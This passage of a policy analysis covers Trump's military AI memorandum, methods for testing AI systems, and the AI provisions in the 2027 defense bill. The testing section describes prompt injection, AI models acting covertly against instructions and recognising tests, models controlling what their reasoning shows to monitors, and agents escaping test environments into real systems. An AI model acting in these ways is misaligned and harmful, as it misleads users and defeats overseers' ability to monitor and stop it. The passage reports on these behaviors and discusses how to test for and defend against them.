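The officials who write the strategy will decide what it contains. A sensible minimum would be to encrypt stored weights, require two people to approve any copy, log every access and check the hash of each model before loading it. They could also require agencies to practice for incidents. Trump defines "AI incident response" in section 6 to cover both attacks and ordinary malfunctions, but never uses the term elsewhere in the public text. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or the classified annex may use it.

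Four White House officials must review the strategy before publication, so it may have been finished on time and still be under review. Meanwhile, the administration has started a second effort on standards. After six companies signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to put the accord into practice (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under this plan, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards. Clayton is also one of the three officials responsible for the section 5(e) strategy. He could use it to set a minimum that the industry's standards must meet, or he could adopt whatever the companies write.

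### Testing the four required properties

Section 5(f) calls for standard methods of "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it is useful for the job. A translation model might pass verification by processing intercepted messages at the required speed and accuracy, but fail validation because analysts misread its output. The methods must also cover "conformity verification", presumably a check that the installed system is the one that passed testing, and "sustainment", which probably means retesting it after changes.

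They will need to measure the four properties that section 2(c) requires of every AI system agencies adopt. In section 5(d), Trump also tells agencies to prioritize research on technologies that make these properties possible, tacitly admitting that current models fall short. Section 2(c) may allow for this, because it says systems must be "designed to be" reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

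Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". An evaluator can measure it by giving a model many realistic tasks, repeating them, and counting the failures. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, the evaluator needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Even that failure rate may be too high for each step of an agent's work. An agent that takes 500 steps on a job, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal error at each, will finish only about 61% of its jobs. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, has argued that evaluations are more statistically sound when evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyze the results. With enough tasks of the right kind, the results are fairly trustworthy, but only for conditions like those in the test.

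Robustness means keeping up performance "under a variety of circumstances", including ones the designers did not intend. For example, if analysts use a model to summarize captured documents, a tester can hide a sentence in one of them telling the model to leave out a particular enemy unit, then count how often the model obeys. Hiding instructions this way is called prompt injection, and no known defense reliably stops it. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to break 12 published defenses against prompt injection and similar tricks. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had let through almost no attacks in their original tests. The researchers did better because they adapted their attacks to each defense, as a foreign intelligence service would, so a robustness score based on a fixed list of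 attacks means very little.

Steerability is harder to test. Vinh Nguyen takes it to mean that a system follows the commander's intent (Nguyen and Horowitz). An evaluator can give a model an objective that conflicts with its habits, then compare its behavior when it seems to be observed with its behavior when it doesn't. But a good score is weak evidence of how the model will behave on a real mission, because it may recognize the test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly against instructions from 13% to 0.4%. The model had also become better at recognizing tests, which may explain part of the improvement. Researchers can look for objectives inside the weights instead, but they cannot yet do this reliably for a whole frontier model.

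An evaluator could test controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system, by running an agent on a sealed copy of a military network, leaving an escape route it is likely to try, and seeing whether a separate team notices and stops it. The useful measurements are the share of escape attempts the team catches and how long the team takes to halt the agent.

This kind of test became more important in 2026, when agents from several leading developers left their test environments and broke into real organizations' systems. In some cases the testers had connected the environment to the internet by mistake. Monitoring has also become harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning, and that they can partly control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A team that reads an agent's reasoning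 to catch bad plans could miss some of them. For now, agencies would do better to rely on technical limits that the agent can't remove by arguing, such as a network with no outside connection and a switch that cuts its access to the computers. Those limits also need testing by people who assume the agent will try to get around them.

### The NSA or the civilian institute

Trump left the testing methods to the security agencies and gave the Commerce Department's testing center no role. He did not address the memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department were already disputing in May who should evaluate models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

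The main argument for using the NSA is that it can test a model on real secret documents, and against methods that foreign hackers actually use, without revealing either. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said in August that it wanted access to "all the models", though he did not say which companies had agreed (Defense One). The civilian center also has good access. Under its May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, developers may hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The center's main weakness is still a lack of technical staff and computing power, Jessica Ji of CSET told ABC 17 News.

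The NSA is less independent than the civilian center, since it uses the models it tests and answers to a Secretary who wants them in service quickly. It is also more secretive. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained on X that, under the June executive order, developers can't see or contest the agency's classified benchmark (Breaking Defense (2026)). Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, told Fortune that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan (2026)). The civilian center isn't fully independent either, because it belongs to a department that promotes American business.

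For a while in June, it looked as if the center would stop publishing. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the center to stop. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the center publish its research where possible. He argued that outside researchers build on its findings, and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid them. He also wanted the center and the NSA to work together.

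The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. It has published a good deal since June, including assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing (NIST). On 24 November it released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The public can comment until 22 February 2027.

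The two kinds of testing would work best together. Methods for measuring reliability or catching an escaping agent are mostly not secret, and outside experts would improve them, so the civilian center could publish them and the NSA could add classified tests for particular missions. Section 5(f) allows this, since it requires publication "where appropriate," but it does not require the NSA to use the public methods. Nguyen wants Congress to pay for independent evaluation, which would give agencies a second opinion on models their leaders are eager to use.

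## June to December: Congress and the defense bill

Congress can pass laws that bind Trump's successors, which he cannot do by memorandum. It can also forbid a use of AI, supply or withhold money, and require the Pentagon to report to congressional committees. Several senators proposed laws on military AI around the time of the memorandum, and in June a Senate committee put much of what they proposed into the annual defense bill. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

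Congress normally passes two defense laws a year. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and authorizes spending, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so members use it to carry measures that would probably fail on their own. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Some of them overlap with NSPM-11:

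- The Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, and give its reasons and the expected duration.
- A steering committee of senior officials must report by 31 January 2027 on how the Pentagon should govern advanced AI, including systems that approach human-level general ability.
- A separate team has until June 2027 to develop a standard way to assess AI models.
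- The Pentagon must write security practices against insider threats, poisoned data and tampering, and apply them to AI contractors.

The last of these could give legal force to the baseline security practices that Trump ordered in section 5(e). The standard assessments look too slow, because Trump gave agencies 120 days to speed up model purchases, while the assessment team has about 18 months to produce its method. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to apply the method to major systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users.

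### The Democrats' bills

Five bills from Senate Democrats fed into the debate over the next NDAA:

- Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced hers before June. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment.
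- Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced *S. 4656* (2026) on 2 June. The Secretary would designate "high-consequence" uses of AI, a category that includes support for lethal targeting and surveillance at home. This resembles the "high-impact" uses in the Biden framework. She would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.
- Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, working with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Besides human responsibility for the use of force, it covers records of how weapons select targets and training for their operators.
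- Adam Schiff of California proposed the *HALO Act* (2026), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets alone.
- Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June.

Because of the "or" in Schiff's definition, a drone that recognized tanks on its own would count as autonomous even if an operator had to confirm each one. Under Directive 3000.09, the operator's confirmation would keep the drone out of that category.

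Coons and Reed had the most influence, because Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill. Their proposal would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI, but with continuous human oversight. Officials would sort weapons and other AI systems into two levels of risk, and the *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Coons' office explains that the amount of oversight would depend on the level.

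Like the directive, Coons and Reed's bill would require one review before a weapon is developed and another before it is fielded. The bill would assign both to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the second. This is weaker than the directive, which requires three officials for each review, but the bill is stricter in making approvals expire after three years.

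The reviews would also cover any "artificial intelligence capability", but the bill exempts systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's lawyers could probably use that exemption for Maven, the targeting software that the directive does not cover, even though "artificial intelligence capability" sounds broad enough to include it.

The bill's ban on surveillance has a similar problem. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used". These words seem aimed at phone location records that agencies buy from data brokers. However, the ban does not apply to activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". An agency that believes it may lawfully buy and search the records would claim this exception, so the bill would largely leave open whether the practice is legal, as NSPM-11 did.

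Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that the bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The bill sets no numerical threshold, but it would let the Secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if he finds it safer and more reliable than a supervised one. He would have to notify the defense committees, and the exemption would fail if any of them objected within 30 days. This committee veto may be unconstitutional, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law.

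### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The bill's rules on military AI largely follow the Coons–Reed bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted these rules into the basic text, so they did not depend on a party-line vote on an amendment.

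The committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It specified that weapons must therefore be designed so that operators can supervise them, intervene and end an attack. Each weapon must also have a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, give operators enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

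The records could be the most useful of these. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could find out what information the software had used and how old it was. But this would work only if the rule covered both the missile and the software that recommended the target.

The text would also turn the directive's review process into law, so Hegseth could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the testing rule will have little effect unless Congress restores the money.

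The committee also banned the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar rule had lapsed with Biden's framework. The text did not include Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting or the more specific protections against domestic surveillance in the other Democrats' bills. However, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee did ban using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States.

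Under Kelly's provision, Hegseth could still update the directive as Trump ordered, but he could not go below the statute's minimum, which does not require a person to approve each strike. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) therefore slightly overstate the provision's effect when they write, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that it would effectively override Trump's order. Kelly voted against the whole bill because of its cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress.

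### The House bill and the memorandum

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version, H.R. 8800, late on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Trump signed NSPM-11 the next day, so the committee was not responding to it. The House committee told the Pentagon to write a policy, while the Senate committee wrote much of the policy itself.

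| Subject | Senate committee's text | House committee's text | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | Policy must preserve command responsibility and include a way to identify who authorized each use of force | Commanders and agency heads are accountable at every level |
| Stopping a weapon | Operators can intervene or end an attack; fail-safe for manual control | Policy must identify who supervises and ends the use of force | Systems must be "controllable" |
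| Directive 3000.09 | Puts its review process into law | Pentagon must update it within a year of enactment | Hegseth had to update it by 3 September 2026 and must review it yearly |
| AI that helps choose targets | Records of the data and logic behind target selection | Guidelines for software that plans operations or recommends targets | No specific rule |
| Legal force | Binds later presidents | Binds later presidents | Any president can revoke it |

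The House text is better on targeting software because it would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force, including the choice of weapon for a target (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Those guidelines would clearly cover Maven. The Senate text is stronger on almost everything else, because the House would let the Pentagon decide how strict its own policy should be. A final bill could easily combine the two.

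Neither approach deals fully with waivers. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not directly address the directive's existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. They also suggest requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress again when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

In July, House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett proposed a tougher rule. For five years, commanders would have to check every AI-generated target against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defense would be exempt. The check would catch targets that software had invented or misread, but it might not have saved the school in Minab, because a source that does not use AI can still be an out-of-date database. Requiring recent information would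 be at least as useful.

### Vendors' limits and supply-chain designations

Coons and Reed presented their bill partly as a response to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They criticized attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards (Office of Senator Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). But the main part of their bill has no rule on usage policies and does not change either statute Hegseth used to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

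The Senate NDAA, *S. 4784* (2026), has sections on "information relating to supply chain risk" and on competition in AI procurement. Neither heading mentions a vendor's right to limit how the government uses its model, and published accounts of the bill describe no such right. If Congress passed the bill without adding anything on the subject, the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 supply-chain act would stand, and agencies could keep using section 3(b) of NSPM-11 to end contracts.

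The bill could still settle part of the dispute indirectly. If Congress outlawed the two uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them without any company having to insist. Vinh Nguyen favors roughly this solution. I think it is better than leaving the limits to each vendor, because a law would apply to every supplier and voters could hold legislators responsible for it. But the committee's ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" permits many weapons that Anthropic's policy would not, and Anthropic could still object to those.

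The more immediate change for vendors is section 1634 of the Senate bill, which would require large AI contractors to report on their security. It would cover companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years and have, or are seeking, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. It would also cover contractors that use such a company's model, and they would have to get the information from the developer.

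A covered company would have to describe how it vets staff and protects its model weights, and confirm every 90 days that the information was still accurate. It would also have to report "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evading safeguards or taking unauthorized action. If an incident posed an acute risk to national security, the company would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who would then have a week to tell the armed services committees.

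Several times in 2026, developers' AI agents broke out of tests and entered other organizations' computers. If another such break-in posed an acute risk to national security, members of Congress would hear about it within about ten days, though the public might not. By contrast, sharing information with the government under section 4(c) of NSPM-11 is voluntary for companies. Section 1634 would probably deter some smaller contractors from building on a frontier model, because they would depend on its developer for sensitive information.

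Other parts of the Senate bill support Trump's aims, including sections on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform, using AI agents on a large scale, and building prototypes of secure data centers. Another section would authorize a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command but not require it, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. That section could provide the legislation Hegseth needs for his Autonomous Warfare Command.

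### Why the bills stalled

The AI provisions had little to do with the delay. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon, which the war with Iran made worse.

On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on taking up the bill (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats had blocked it because of the war. On 22 July the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Most Democrats voted no, also because of the war.

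House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, but Republican leaders in the Senate said they did not have the votes for it.

The full Senate had not passed a version by 15 October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text. In early December, lawmakers were still considering additions, including tougher export controls on AI chips, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no final text agreed by the two chambers,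 so it is too early to say which AI provisions will survive. Congress often finishes the NDAA in December, and negotiators from both chambers can drop or rewrite anything in it.

The spending bill was also late. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four committees that handle the defense budget had finished their work by August. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its draft in mid-November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $1.07 trillion for the Pentagon, and a summary by the committee's Republicans emphasizes munitions, drones and missile defense.

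Until that bill passes, the Pentagon presumably must rely on temporary funding, which usually continues existing programs and restricts new ones. That restriction would probably delay any new secure computing centers under section 4(b) of NSPM-11.

### Congress or commanders

Reactions to the memorandum only partly followed party lines. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it despite wanting stricter rules for AI companies, while civil liberties groups objected. In Congress, Republicans on the Senate committee accepted rules written mainly by Democrats. The rules were easier for them to accept because they also endorse wider use of autonomous weapons.

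Supporters of legislation want someone to be clearly responsible when a weapon makes a mistake. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that the public and allies worry about civilian deaths with no "clear human decision-maker in the chain". A statute would also let Congress require reports that NSPM-11 does not.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such rules to commanders, who know the enemy, the terrain and the weapon. They can change an order in an hour, while Congress might need a year to correct a mistake in a law. For example, a rule that required constant contact with an operator could leave troops without a working drone as soon as an enemy jammed its signal. As a compromise, Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them.

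This argument is strongest for technical requirements. It hardly applies to incident reports, which do not slow anyone down in battle, or to domestic surveillance, where there is no battlefield. Commanders also have an interest in how strictly the rules bind them. It would probably be best for Congress to set the prohibitions, reporting duties and minimum review, and leave tactics to the military.

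### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. If the NDAA is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January, it will expire along with the separate AI bills, and Democrats would write the first draft of a new one. Reed and Coons are in line to lead the two Senate panels where they are now the senior Democrats, so that draft would probably include much of their text.

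The new majorities' committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent, and the law firm WilmerHale expects them to do both (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). They could demand the overdue policy on AI in national security systems, a list of waivers for vendors, or the Pentagon's findings on the Minab strike. They could also question officials about the steering committee's report on advanced AI, due at the end of January. Hegseth might resist, but he would find it harder to ignore a committee that also decides on his budget.

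Passing legislation is harder. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI laws have become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. The NDAA is their best chance. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.
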